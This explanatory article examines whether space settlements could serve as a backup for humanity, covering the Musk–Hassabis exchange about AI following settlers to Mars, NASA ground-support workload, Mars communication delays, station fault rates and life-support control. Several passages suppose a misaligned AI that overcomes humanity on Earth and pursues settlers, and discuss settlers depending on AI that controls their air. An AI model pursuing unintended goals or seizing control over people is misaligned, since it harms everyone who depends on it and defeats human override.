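# Dependence of space settlements on advanced AI and autonomous systems

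## Space settlement as a backup for humanity, and the problem of AI

Space settlement means people living permanently beyond Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars, on asteroids or in large stations in free space. Nobody does so yet. The crews of orbital stations stay for months and depend on supplies brought up by rocket and on controllers and engineers on the ground. Advocates of settlement give many reasons for it, including science, minerals and adventure. Another is insurance, because people living elsewhere could carry on if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth.

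Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of this insurance. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, SpaceX describes its mission as making life "multiplanetary" and says it wants to build a base on the Moon and cities on other planets. Musk long talked mainly about Mars, but in February 2026 he gave the Moon priority, according to Reuters' *SpaceX Backburners Mars Expedition for Self-Growing Moon City* (2026). His reason was that securing the future of civilization came first and the Moon was faster. He thought a "self-growing city" there was possible in under ten years, and that work on a Martian city could start in five to seven. SpaceX is more guarded with investors. It warns in its filing that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never make money,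 according to Echo Wang's Reuters report *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

### The backup argument

The simplest argument for space settlement as a backup is that a single disaster is less likely to kill everyone if people live in several places instead of one. For example, an asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would not hit Mars.

The value of such a backup depends on how likely these disasters are. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a blog post replying to a scornful editorial in The Economist, gives rough figures. The average mammal species lasts about a million years. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, so their risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers is probably below one in a million per year. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and technologies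 not yet invented look far more dangerous, and people create new dangers much faster than nature does. The Economist had objected that extinction means killing everyone, which neither wars nor diseases do. The post replies that a lesser disaster could still wreck civilization and leave the survivors exposed to the next one.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that over a century Earth has a 1 percent chance of a local catastrophe that kills everyone on it, a Mars settlement independently has the same chance, and there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone on both. With everybody on Earth, the chance of extinction is about 1.5 percent. With the settlement it drops to about 0.51 percent, which is the 0.5 percent shared risk plus a 0.01 percent chance of two separate local disasters. The settlement therefore removes nearly all of the local risk but none of the shared risk,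 a limit that the philosopher Toby Ord has also stressed in writing about correlated risks. The Oxford post concedes that this limit applies to AI, because a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone. It adds that dispersion at least gives people time to respond, and that reducing the one-world risks would be valuable anyway.

All of this assumes that the settlement outlives Earth. A *hedge* is a measure that keeps its value when the thing insured is lost, but a Martian town that depended on cargo from Earth would last only until its stores ran out. The backup argument therefore requires a *self-sufficient settlement*, a community off Earth that could survive indefinitely if all supply and contact from Earth stopped. This would be very hard to achieve. A reader commenting under the Oxford post pointed to Antarctica, a far gentler place than Mars, where no colony covers its own costs,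 let alone supplies all its own needs.

Shelters on Earth are another possible refuge. The post acknowledges that they would cost much less than a Mars settlement and would protect against some threats. The advantage of Mars is its isolation. The voyage acts as a quarantine, any weapon has to cross interplanetary space, and the communication delay slows the spread of dangerous information.

### The lunch at SpaceX

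The best-known AI-related objection to the plan dates from 2012. Two years earlier, Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build a machine able to do anything the brain can do. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, reports that Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by the investment fund of Peter Thiel, which had put money into both men's companies. Hassabis later toured SpaceX headquarters and had lunch with Musk, who explained that he meant to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work so long as superintelligent machines, more capable than any human, did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk had not thought of that danger and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

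Other accounts differ in ways that affect the argument. In *The control key* (2023), which quotes Hassabis directly, Musk presented Mars as a way to preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, which makes AI one more reason to go. In a New York Times interview excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2025), Thiel said that Hassabis had told Musk his AI would be able to "follow you to Mars", which would mean that going does not help. According to Thiel, Musk went quiet and did not fully absorb the point until 2024. Fox News, citing a Business Insider report, describes the AI "accompanying" the settlers and bringing about the colony's destruction. These are recollections and retellings from a decade or more after the event, so their exact wording is not reliable.

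### AI from outside and AI within

The Fox News version blends two objections that call for different answers.

Hassabis raised the invasion objection in the New York Times account. It concerns *misaligned AI*, which competently pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what they do intend. If a misaligned system had overcome humanity on Earth, it might send machines or messages after the people who had left. The objection would apply even to a Martian village with no computers. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the attacker's reach and motives, and the natural defences are distance, early warning and a large number of scattered settlements.

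The dependence objection is that settlers could not escape the risks of AI by leaving Earth, because they would need AI to run systems such as their air supply. This risk would remain even if every AI on Earth behaved perfectly. The AI would not have to be hostile, since a control system could also kill people by misjudging the oxygen level. Distance from Earth would help protect a settlement from an outside attack, but it would make an internal failure worse because the engineers who might have fixed the system would be on another planet. A hundred settlements scattered through the asteroid belt might well escape pursuit and still be vulnerable to the same failure if they all ran the same control software.

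The kind of machine a settlement needs determines how serious the dependence is. An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for a stated period without human instruction, and it may or may not use AI. Examples include the Falcon 9 booster, which steers itself to a landing, and the software that NASA's Perseverance rover uses to navigate on Mars between commands from Earth. Both are narrow systems that do a job their engineers can describe in advance. *Advanced AI* means AI that can plan, diagnose and solve unfamiliar problems across many fields at least as well as human experts.

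If a settlement can run on narrow systems, the main danger is that equipment will break or meet conditions its designers did not foresee. If it cannot survive without advanced AI, its people also have to worry about that AI's goals. They might then need *solved alignment* before their settlement could count as a hedge against AI. Solved alignment means methods that give justified confidence that any AI built with them is aligned, even when it is more capable than its overseers. Ordinary testing may not provide that confidence, because overseers' tests may miss problems in a system more capable than they are.

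### Four kinds of dependence

A settlement could depend heavily on AI for some jobs and hardly at all for others. Most of the examples below come from *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey that proposes treating the use of AI in space as its own field of research.

People in pressure suits are slow builders, and they are few and expensive to keep alive. A radio signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so operators on Earth cannot control an excavator there in real time. Wang therefore describes construction by mixed teams of robots that excavate, process material and fabricate structures, such as landing pads and protective banks made from local soil. Planning software assigns the tasks and keeps the robots from getting in each other's way. Current plans also generally send robots ahead of people.

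Once people arrive, the habitat has to run hour by hour. Wang's example is MELiSSA, a European Space Agency programme studying a loop of linked compartments in which microbes, plants and chemical processes turn waste into oxygen, water and food. A disturbance in one compartment spreads to the others. For example, the load on the loop changes when the crew exercises more, and the plants get fewer nutrients when the microbes slow down. Some important conditions, such as the health of a microbial culture, have to be inferred from indirect readings. Wang proposes using AI to estimate these conditions, forecast how close the loop is to instability, and adjust lighting, flow rates or recycling times before problems occur.

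Equipment also wears out, and on Mars the next delivery may be years away. It may never come if a catastrophe on Earth has ended resupply, which is the case a backup is meant for. Settlers would then have to make parts and supplies from what they had on hand. In one study described by Fox News, an AI-guided robot chemist produced catalysts for releasing oxygen from Martian ores without human intervention, a search that might have taken human chemists lifetimes. Producing a catalyst is far from manufacturing a replacement pump, but the example shows why a settlement could depend heavily on AI, since the AI did the research as well as the labour.

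The last need is expert knowledge, since a small community cannot include a specialist in every disease, alloy and software fault. Astronauts today call Earth for help. Wang proposes using onboard AI instead, as "an embedded mission-control capability that lives with the crew". It would interpret sensor readings using a *digital twin* (a running simulation of the habitat) and carry out safety measures that people had approved beforehand. It would refer ambiguous cases to the crew and, when communications allowed, to experts on Earth, though a self-sufficient settlement may have lost contact with Earth permanently.

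These dependences differ in how quickly a failure causes harm. If the construction robots stop before anyone has left Earth, the project is delayed. If control of the air loop stops, the settlers have only until their stored air runs out to restore it. A lack of expertise may go unnoticed for years and then suddenly become critical. The dependences also differ in how much intelligence they require. Hourly control is repetitive and has known targets, so it is a reasonable candidate for narrow automation, whereas replacing a planet's worth of specialists seems to require advanced AI.

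### Partner or danger

Wang welcomes all this, calling AI a "central enabler" of life beyond Earth. In a long-lived community, he sees it becoming part of the social infrastructure, monitoring people for signs of stress and poor sleep as well as checking for leaks. Under what he calls "assured autonomy", routine actions may run automatically within fixed limits, but people make the irreversible decisions. The system must show the evidence behind its advice, and the crew must always be able to override it.

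The survey's optimism depends on systems being "assured", but by its own account engineers do not yet know how to prove that they are. Wang's list of unsolved problems says that systems based on machine learning are often opaque and can behave unpredictably in novel situations, and that it is extremely difficult to show they will act safely across the range of things that go wrong in space. Even Perseverance's driving software, which has a far smaller job than keeping a town alive, took years of development and trials on Earth with a twin of the rover, and engineers could fully prove it only on real Martian terrain.

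Musk has moved in Wang's direction. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that he told The Economist in July 2026 that Mars had only ever been a means of preserving human consciousness and that AI would necessarily be part of any future plan. SpaceX acquired xAI, his AI company, in February 2026, and its prospectus presents AI as something that "accelerates" the mission to other planets. Yet he still fears AI. Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* covers an interview in which he listed a superintelligence that "goes rogue" beside nuclear war and natural disaster, and proposed keeping a copy of all human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He gave no budget or date. An archive needs no life support, so the dependence objection hardly applies to it, but it would preserve human knowledge and not people.

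Critics who see the settlers' dependence as a danger have so far tended to worry about who owns the machines. In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, the science writer Adam Becker says residents of a Musk colony would rely on SpaceX for everything, "even the air they breathe". He is criticising corporate control, and would presumably object just as strongly if people ran the air plant by hand. But his reasoning also applies to AI, because whoever or whatever operates the life support has power over the residents that they cannot escape by leaving. SpaceX now builds AI as well as rockets, so both worries may end up applying to the same company.

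Wang would answer both with the override, which works if the settlers can do the job themselves once they have switched the AI off. They could probably handle a stuck valve, but it is much less clear that they could take over a drifting biological loop before the air went bad, in a habitat whose designers installed AI because the crew lacked time and specialists.

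## Running a settlement without mission control

Astronauts on the International Space Station also lack time and specialists, but they can rely on Houston for both. This *ground support* consists of controllers and engineers on Earth who monitor, command and repair a crewed spacecraft remotely. A settlement cut off from Earth would have to do all of that work itself, with its own people or machines. The amount of work ground support does for the station is therefore a reasonable first measure of how much a settlement would need AI.

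### What the ground does now

According to *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, more than 80 experts are ready to respond when something breaks on the station. They come from 22 specialities, such as thermal control, each with its own desk in mission control. Together they have over 600 years of experience at those desks.

*Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, by Wu, Parisi and colleagues, describes how mission control is organised. About 16 to 24 flight controllers work in the front room, each a specialist in one system who has completed a long certification. More controllers and engineers support them from back rooms. A separate Mission Evaluation Room houses engineers from NASA and from Boeing, which built most of the American hardware. They all communicate over audio channels called voice loops, and a controller may have to follow more than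 a dozen at once.

Controllers on the ground watch the station's data around the clock, with slightly fewer staff at night. Valinia, Allen and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)*, a NASA safety assessment, that the station has more than 300,000 sensors and can send over 30,000 readings to the ground every ten seconds. Astronauts normally don't see this data because they aren't expected to monitor it, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. Controllers also send most of the commands. During complicated repairs, they follow the astronaut's work by video and voice and often read out the steps.

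### Delay and blackout

Mission control depends on nearly instant communication. Apollo crews on the Moon waited about three seconds for a signal to travel to Earth and back. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) projects a wait of 5 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, because the agency's deep-space antenna network now adds its own delays.

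Communication delays are much longer for Mars. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, puts the longest one-way delay at about 22 minutes, so a reply from Earth could take 44 minutes or more. Even when the planets are closest, a signal's round trip takes about eight minutes.

About every 26 months, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars. Charged particles from the Sun distort radio signals that pass near it, so contact fails before the Sun blocks the path between the planets. McBrayer and colleagues assumed that contact fails whenever Mars appears within two degrees of the Sun, which gives blackouts of 9 to 16 days between 2034 and 2049, with an average just under 12. A more robust radio link that worked to within one degree would cut the average to about three days. A relay spacecraft far ahead of or behind Earth in its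 orbit could pass signals around the Sun and avoid the blackout, but it would add about five minutes to the delay each way.

Engineers can therefore prevent the blackouts by paying for a relay, but they can't shorten the delay below the travel time of light. A settlement might even want to keep the blackouts, since each would test how well it managed without contact with Earth. The test would be an easy one, because everyone would know when it would end and could postpone risky work until then.

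### Which jobs have to move

Parisi and colleagues estimated which safety-critical jobs mission control would have to hand over as the delay grew. They searched transcripts and records of incidents on Apollo and the station for moments when advice from the ground would have come too late.

| Round-trip delay | Where it applies | What has to move on board |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Space station | Almost nothing; the ground commands the vehicle and can step in at once |
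| About 3 seconds | Apollo on the Moon | Piloting and other direct control by hand |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Artemis on the Moon | Checking the crew's work while they do it |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Early in a flight to Mars | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes or more | Mars, most of the time | All immediate operations, including the response to unforeseen faults |

Even a few seconds of communication delay can matter. During Apollo 16, a controller saw loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told the astronaut's companion to secure them before they snagged. With a 12-second round-trip delay, the warning might have come after the damage. In the far more serious Apollo 13 emergency, an oxygen tank exploded, and controllers believed that one of the ship's fuel cells had 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, though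 the data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while talking to three astronauts who were each doing a different task and asking questions about it.

The table's figures for delays longer than three seconds are informed guesses, because no crew has flown with a longer delay. Experiments on Earth have not filled the gap. In *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reviewed 22 experimental papers and found only four that tested problem-solving under a delay like that of Mars. All four used a delay of five minutes each way, although the maximum is 22. The exact thresholds hardly matter for a Martian settlement, though, because its delay exceeds all of them most of the time, and would exceed them permanently if the settlement lost contact with Earth for good.

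### How often urgent faults occur

NASA's records suggest that urgent faults are too common for a settlement to rely on good equipment and luck. The agency logs problems on the International Space Station as items for investigation. In *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*, Panontin, Parisi and colleagues found 67 high-priority items in that database from 2002 to 2019.

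NASA's researchers disagree about how many of the 67 were urgent failures of the station itself. McTigue and colleagues gave 18. Panontin and colleagues linked 35 to malfunctions in systems such as power, cooling and life support, but did not say that all of them were urgent. Later papers give 33 vehicle incidents that required urgent diagnosis. The best figure is 33, because Wu and colleagues explain their criteria. An incident counted if it affected a critical system, used up an essential resource such as air, or involved real uncertainty, meaning that no procedure existed, engineers had to work out the cause, and harm might follow quickly. An engineer with relevant expertise judged each case.

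*Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) averages the 33 incidents from 2001 to 2019 at about 1.7 a year. In the first six years, when the station was new, the rate was 3 to 4 a year. Apollo had a worse record. By the same criteria, 35 of its 362 recorded anomalies were significant, and they affected 10 of the 11 crewed missions, all of which lasted less than two weeks.

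A three-year trip to Mars at the station's average rate would have 3 × 1.7 = 5.1 urgent incidents. If they occur independently, the chance of having none is e<sup>−5.1</sup>, or about 0.6 percent. Real faults tend to cluster, since one breakdown can cause another, so both a quiet trip and several emergencies at once are more likely than the formula implies. The average rate may also be too low. Valinia and colleagues note that a mission of two or three years would fall entirely within the ship's breaking-in period, and at the station's early rate a three-year crew should expect 9 to 12 incidents.

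The station's crews survived all 33 of their incidents. A settlement's survival would depend on the share of incidents that its people could not resolve, and over a long period that share has to be tiny. Suppose a settlement has the station's average rate for 50 years, or 85 incidents, and that any unresolved incident kills everyone. Settlers who resolved 99 percent of their incidents would have only a 43 percent chance of lasting the 50 years. For a 90 percent chance, they could fail to resolve only about one incident in 800. This model is harsh, because a real settlement could have several habitats to retreat to, and many unresolved faults would disable a machine without killing anyone. However, a town would contain much more equipment than the station does, so it could have more incidents.

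### Cooling Loop A

The best-documented example of what ground controllers contribute began on 11 December 2013 on the International Space Station, which removes heat from its equipment with two loops of circulating ammonia. Cooling Loop A became too cold to operate safely, and the station's software shut down the loop's pump. This kind of software, called *fault detection, isolation and recovery*, notices a fault, finds the failed part and switches to a safe state. The shutdown kept the loop from freezing but left about half of the station's equipment in danger of overheating, because the other loop could not carry the full heat load.

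Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reconstructed what happened next in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, using meeting documents and published accounts. Mission control told the crew about the fault and asked them to carry on with their day. Within minutes, controllers began trying to restart the pump, a procedure they had to finish within the first few hours. Others worked out which equipment they could switch off and which they had to move to backup cooling. They also prepared for another failure, since a fault in the second loop would have left the station without cooling.

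The pump restarted, but half an hour into the incident the loop was still colder than it should have been. Controllers suspected a valve that set how much ammonia went through the cold part of the loop. They had ordered it to bypass the cooling completely, but the temperature readings suggested it was still open. They commanded it through its full range and found that its position was far off. Meanwhile, engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room searched the valve's manufacturing and operating records, which existed only on the ground, and calculated how the ammonia would behave at different temperatures and pressures.

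Over the following days the teams tried several ways to warm the loop from the ground, including moving the valve outside its normal limits. None worked, and astronauts eventually replaced the whole pump module on a spacewalk. By then four shifts of operators and engineers had worked on the problem around the clock for 12 days. Until spacewalk preparations began, the crew had done little except help switch off equipment at the end of their working day.

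### The same failure on the way to Mars

Valinia and colleagues then reconsidered the incident as if it had happened to four astronauts on their way to Mars, with a delay of 20 minutes each way. Controllers on Earth would learn about the shutdown 20 minutes late, and their first advice would reach the crew at least 40 minutes after the event. They could not safely operate the valve or the pump remotely, because the ship's condition might have changed by the time a command arrived. Flight controllers call sending commands in this situation "commanding in the blind".

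The astronauts would therefore have to start alone. In the first half hour they would face more than 30 alarms from several systems and would have to work out that one stopped pump had caused them all. One astronaut would run the restart procedure while a second checked each step, as two people do in mission control. The other two would watch equipment temperatures and decide what to switch off. If the procedure reached a step where the crew would normally ask Houston, waiting for an answer would take at least 40 minutes.

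When the loop kept getting colder, the crew would have to test the valve themselves, and a wrong conclusion could be fatal. If they assumed the valve had obeyed their command to bypass the cooling, they might leave ammonia circulating that was cold enough to freeze the heat exchanger and cause a disastrous leak. If they were too cautious and left the pump off, essential equipment would overheat. The ground would still help over the following days by analysing data and proposing tests, but each exchange could take up to an hour.

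The replay's designers wanted to find out what the crew would need, so they assumed that the astronauts would find the fault and finish the restart procedure in time. One of the controllers who had handled the real incident took part in interviews about it, and the team judged the replay's timeline plausible. But nobody tested whether four people in a simulator could handle the fault. Parisi and colleagues expect that it would be an "overwhelming amount of work" for them. Valinia and colleagues calculate that, before allowing for sleep, each of four astronauts would have to do the work of 8 people on the ground in normal times and 21 during an emergency.

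### Automatic responses, crew and delayed advice

NASA plans to divide the work on such missions into three layers, which Alonso Vera of NASA's Ames Research Center describes in *From Space to Street* (2025). Software reacts first, using responses that engineers loaded in advance. The crew handles urgent problems that the software cannot, and controllers on Earth manage everything that can wait.

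Cooling Loop A shows why one layer is not enough. The software correctly stopped the pump before anything froze, but its prepared response did not include finding the valve that was out of position. Vera calls the prepared procedures "one failure deep", so a second fault, or an unexpected cause behind the first, quickly leaves people without a procedure that applies. He would give the crew tools for that situation, including physical models of the equipment, statistical methods for estimating its true condition from noisy readings, rule-based programs and machine learning. The astronauts would supply observations and guesses that the sensors could not, and could stop the automation from acting.

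Most of these tools are narrow. Astronauts need a lot of automation to run a ship this way, but they can do without advanced AI as long as they can invent solutions themselves. NASA's researchers think astronauts will have to. "Human innovation will not be replaced by machines," Parisi and colleagues write in their study of the cooling failure, and McTigue and colleagues reject the idea of "mission control in a box". Valinia and colleagues explained in 2022 that the AI of the time was good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at working out causes, and they did not expect it to overtake human problem-solvers in time for NASA's missions.

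That forecast is now weak evidence because it relied on assessments from 2021, and AI has since become far better at the kind of problem that Valinia and colleagues thought it would not be able to handle. Their practical concerns have held up better. Spacecraft computers were much less powerful than those on the ground, and an onboard system can use only the records stored on board. They also cite Air Force researchers who argued in 2011 that intelligent machines were raising operating costs. The machines worked as designed, but people could not follow what they were doing, so more staff had to step in when something unexpected happened. Vera writes that humans and AI "succeed and fail in different ways", which is a good reason to have both.

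If AI can now diagnose unfamiliar faults as well as mission control does, a tiny outpost could survive without mission control, but its crew's lives would depend on that AI. Progress in AI therefore makes small settlements more practical but also more dependent on AI.

### Hundreds of settlers instead of four astronauts

NASA's analysis covers a crew of four who return after two or three years. A self-sufficient settlement would have hundreds or thousands of residents, and the extra people can do much of what a small crew would need AI for. Nuclear submarines stay out of contact for long periods, but Valinia and colleagues point out that they carry 50 to 100 people with the relevant expertise. Keeping one person at each of the 22 consoles around the clock, in three shifts, would take 66 people, plus cover for illness and days off. A town of 500 could probably manage this, though it would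 be a heavy burden alongside farming, medicine, teaching and repairs.

Settlers would also have longer to learn. The experts who support the station each have about eight years of experience with their systems. Settlers who had built an air plant and maintained it for 20 years might know it better than anyone on Earth. Valinia and colleagues expect even a short-term crew to understand its ship better with every fault it handles, although its earlier training fades and its supply of spare parts shrinks.

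*Agent Mars* (2026) simulates a Martian base and illustrates the staff one might have. Its roster includes trauma physicians, intensive-care nurses, a communications group, and a life-support group that manages air, water, heat and dust with the help of automated monitoring. An Earth Liaison handles advice and commercial resupply from Earth, neither of which would be available if Earth were lost.

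Rare knowledge is harder to replace than routine labour. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute after launch and turned its data into apparently random numbers. One controller recognised the pattern because he happened to have seen it in an earlier test, and the crew fixed the problem by switching one device to backup power. On Apollo 15, a warning light suggested that the main engine might fire by itself, and engineer Gary Johnson traced the likely cause to a braided wire inside a switch. Before the Apollo 14 landing, programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had about four hours to find a way around a faulty abort switch, and their first attempts crashed the simulated lander. Wu and colleagues use these stories to show how experts diagnose faults, but the stories also show how many people supported the experts on duty. A settlement of 500 people could staff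 every console and still have nobody who had seen a particular fault before.

An AI trained on every manual, test report and repair log might fill this gap. Settlers would probably need it most in the early years, when their population was smallest, with the fewest experts, and their new equipment had the most faults. They could normally ask Earth for help if they could wait for the answer, but if that help were cut off, they would have to deal with those faults on their own.

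## Keeping air and water within safe limits

Astronauts on the International Space Station do little to regulate the air they breathe. Controllers on the ground normally manage the oxygen supply, although the station's computers can add oxygen automatically when a sensor shows a low level, according to Chen, Reuland and colleagues (2025) in *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS*. *Keeping wastewater flowing into tomorrow's coffee* (2025) describes how controllers in Houston also run the urine recycler, with an astronaut replacing parts when needed. Whether a settlement's own people could do these jobs depends mostly on how quickly a fault would make the air or water dangerous.

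### Following the air and water

*Life support* is the equipment that provides breathable air, drinkable water, and safe temperature and pressure. According to *A Primer on Long-Duration Life Support*, by the blogger mceglowski, an astronaut each day needs about 840 grams of oxygen and 2.8 kilograms of water, and breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Four people would need 48 tons of supplies for a 1,000-day trip to Mars if they recycled nothing, so long missions have to recycle.

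On the station, much of the water that people drink ends up as moisture in the air. Cabin-air units blow the air over a cold surface, where the moisture condenses and runs off to a wastewater tank. A spinning still recovers water from urine. The water processor filters both streams, destroys the remaining contaminants in a hot reactor and adds iodine to stop microbes growing. Some of the clean water goes back to the crew, and some goes to the oxygen generator, which splits it with an electric current. The oxygen enters the cabin. The hydrogen can go to a Sabatier reactor, where it combines with carbon dioxide that another machine has removed from the air:

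CO<sub>2</sub> + 4H<sub>2</sub> → CH<sub>4</sub> + 2H<sub>2</sub>O

The methane is waste, but the water returns to the water processor and can become oxygen again.

Each further step towards complete water recycling recovers less. By mceglowski's figures, the condenser recovers 64 percent of the water, the urine distiller 26 percent and a dryer for the leftover brine 7 percent. A proposed oven for faeces would add 1 percent. The last two machines would together recover only 8 percent of the water, yet they would need spare parts and repairs like the others. The crew could survive a broken brine dryer until the stored water ran out, so mceglowski overstates the danger in saying they will be "just as dead" if any of these machines stops.

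Recycling also links the machines, because one machine's output is another's supply. A fault in one can therefore stop others, whereas in a spacecraft that takes oxygen from a tank and throws its waste overboard, a fault mostly affects only one machine. Chen and colleagues give an example from Node 3, one of the station's modules, where the carbon dioxide remover depends on cool, dry air from the module's cabin-air unit. If that unit fails, the remover must be turned off too, because it has no other direct source of air. The Sabatier reactor then gets no carbon dioxide and stops making water.

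Other faults spread slowly. An ageing heat exchanger lets droplets into the air ducts, and if too much water reaches the carbon dioxide remover, it shortens the life of the beds that dry the incoming air. Somebody who noticed only the rising carbon dioxide might start by repairing the remover instead of the heat exchanger. Hair conditioner and lotion have also crippled the station's water system.

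Good design can limit how far a failure spreads. The American laboratory module has two cabin-air units, and a valve can switch its carbon dioxide remover between them. Any of five units around the station can supply the water processor with condensate, so losing one hardly affects the water supply.

### How long people have to act

Air and water already in the habitat act as a *buffer*, a store that keeps people alive while a process is stopped. For a gas that people add to the air or remove from it, the time available is

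t = V × Δc / (n × q)

where V is the volume of air, Δc is the change in concentration that people can tolerate, n is the number of people and q is the volume of gas that each person adds or removes per day.

A person exhales about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, which fills about 0.55 cubic metres at room temperature and sea-level pressure. If carbon dioxide removal stops in a habitat with 50 cubic metres of air per person, the concentration will rise by two percentage points once each person has exhaled 50 × 0.02 = 1 cubic metre of the gas, which takes 1 / 0.55 = 1.8 days. In a shelter with 5 cubic metres of air per person, the same rise would take a little over four hours.

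If carbon dioxide removal fails, settlers will lose the ability to work effectively before their lives are in danger. The station's remover struggles to get carbon dioxide below 0.35 percent. *ARIA*, a proposal for an AI adviser on Mars, puts the threshold for impaired thinking at a pressure of 7.6 millimetres of mercury, or about 1 percent of sea-level air. With 50 cubic metres each, settlers starting from the station's level would reach this threshold in about 14 hours. They would take about four days to reach 5 percent, the level above which mceglowski says a crew is incapacitated. So they might have most of a week before they die, but only about half a day to diagnose the fault while they can think clearly. Lower levels may also matter. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) reports an experiment at 0.5 percent in which fatigue grew with time, although the volunteers were lying with their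 heads tilted down, which could have tired them anyway.

These figures assume that fans mix the air well. Astronauts have gotten headaches from sleeping in poorly ventilated corners. Oxygen use also varies. *Dynamic Modeling of ALS Systems* (Jones, 2003) gives a range of 0.65 to 1.5 kilograms per person per day, so a crew doing heavy repairs could use up its margin much faster than average.

Running out of oxygen takes longer. During the 1.8 days in which carbon dioxide rises by two points, oxygen would fall from 21 percent to about 18.7 percent, equivalent to the air about 1,000 metres above sea level on Earth. It would take five and a half days to fall to 14 percent, equivalent to about 3,300 metres. Settlers whose oxygen generator failed would therefore have several days to repair it, as long as carbon dioxide removal still worked.

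A pressure leak can be much faster, and its speed depends on the size of the hole rather than the number of people inside. Air escapes into a vacuum at roughly 200 cubic metres per second for each square metre of hole. In a station module of 106 cubic metres, a hole one centimetre across would let out a tenth of the air in about 12 minutes. A hole ten centimetres across would let out the same amount in about 7 seconds, and half the air in under a minute.

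Small leaks are a problem because replacing the lost air uses up stored gas. Jones simulated a ten-module station in which one module lost all its air on day 30 and, after repair, leaked 1 percent of its air per day. Stored nitrogen restored the pressure at once, but the tanks were empty by day 75. Pressure throughout the station was about 10 percent below normal when a delayed cargo ship arrived on day 100, and a settlement cut off from Earth would receive no such shipment.

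| Fault | Approximate time available | Who or what can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-centimetre hole | Seconds | Automatic doors or valves |
| Hydrogen in the oxygen supply | None that is safe to use | Automatic shutdown |
| One-centimetre hole | Minutes | Automatic alarm, then people |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | 14 hours to 1 percent | People |
| Oxygen generation stops | Several days | People |
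| Small leak | Weeks | People, if they have stored gas |

The hydrogen fault is on the list because hydrogen and oxygen can explode when mixed. The station's oxygen generator therefore shuts down automatically if a sensor detects any hydrogen in the oxygen, a lifesaving safeguard that involves no AI.

### From the thermostat to learned control

Harry Jones, the NASA systems engineer who built the leak simulation, describes the main types of controller in a later history, *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (2019). The simplest is a thermostat, which turns a heater on below one temperature and off above another.

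A feedback controller adjusts its output continuously. The usual kind, called PID for proportional, integral and derivative, measures the error e, which is the gap between the target and the reading, and calculates a correction:

u = K<sub>p</sub>e + K<sub>i</sub>∫e dt + K<sub>d</sub> de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants so that the machine reaches its target without swinging back and forth. Cars use this method for cruise control.

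Both types control one quantity at a time. In *supervisory control*, a central computer adjusts the targets of many simple controllers. If clean water ran low, for example, the computer could slow the oxygen generator and let the settlement use stored oxygen until the water processor caught up.

Fault detection, isolation and recovery software, the kind that stopped the pump in Cooling Loop A, often compares sensor readings with a model's predictions. A growing difference suggests a fault, and its pattern may identify the failed part. NASA has certified one such program, the Inductive Monitoring System, for station operations, according to *Finding faults* (2021), but it runs on the ground and reads data the station sends down.

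In learned control, training replaces some of the rules engineers would write. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) explains that in *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions over many simulated runs and receives a numerical reward meant to describe good behaviour. The result is typically a neural network that takes in the current readings and chooses an action. Developers may start training on a textbook model of the machine and then move to a more realistic one.

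### Why NASA turned to better parts

For half a century, NASA has planned to put life support under central automatic control. A 1982 planning document described automation as necessary because the system had so many interacting functions. For Space Station Freedom, the forerunner of the International Space Station, engineers proposed four layers of control, from single racks of equipment to the whole station. *Space Station Freedom ECLSS*, a study from that project, describes life support as especially suitable for automation because it changes slowly, which leaves time to diagnose a fault and work out a good response. The slow pace also gives people time to do this work, which is a reason to leave it to them.

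In the early 1990s, NASA found supervisory control infeasible for the station and expected to add it later, so it gave each machine its own conventional controller. The 2004 specification for the water-recovery system still required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement. Breakdowns in orbit led the agency to work on making the parts more reliable and easier to maintain. *International Space Station as a Testbed* (Brown, Toon and colleagues, 2026) says the purpose of current tests in orbit is to give future missions life support with proven performance and reliability.

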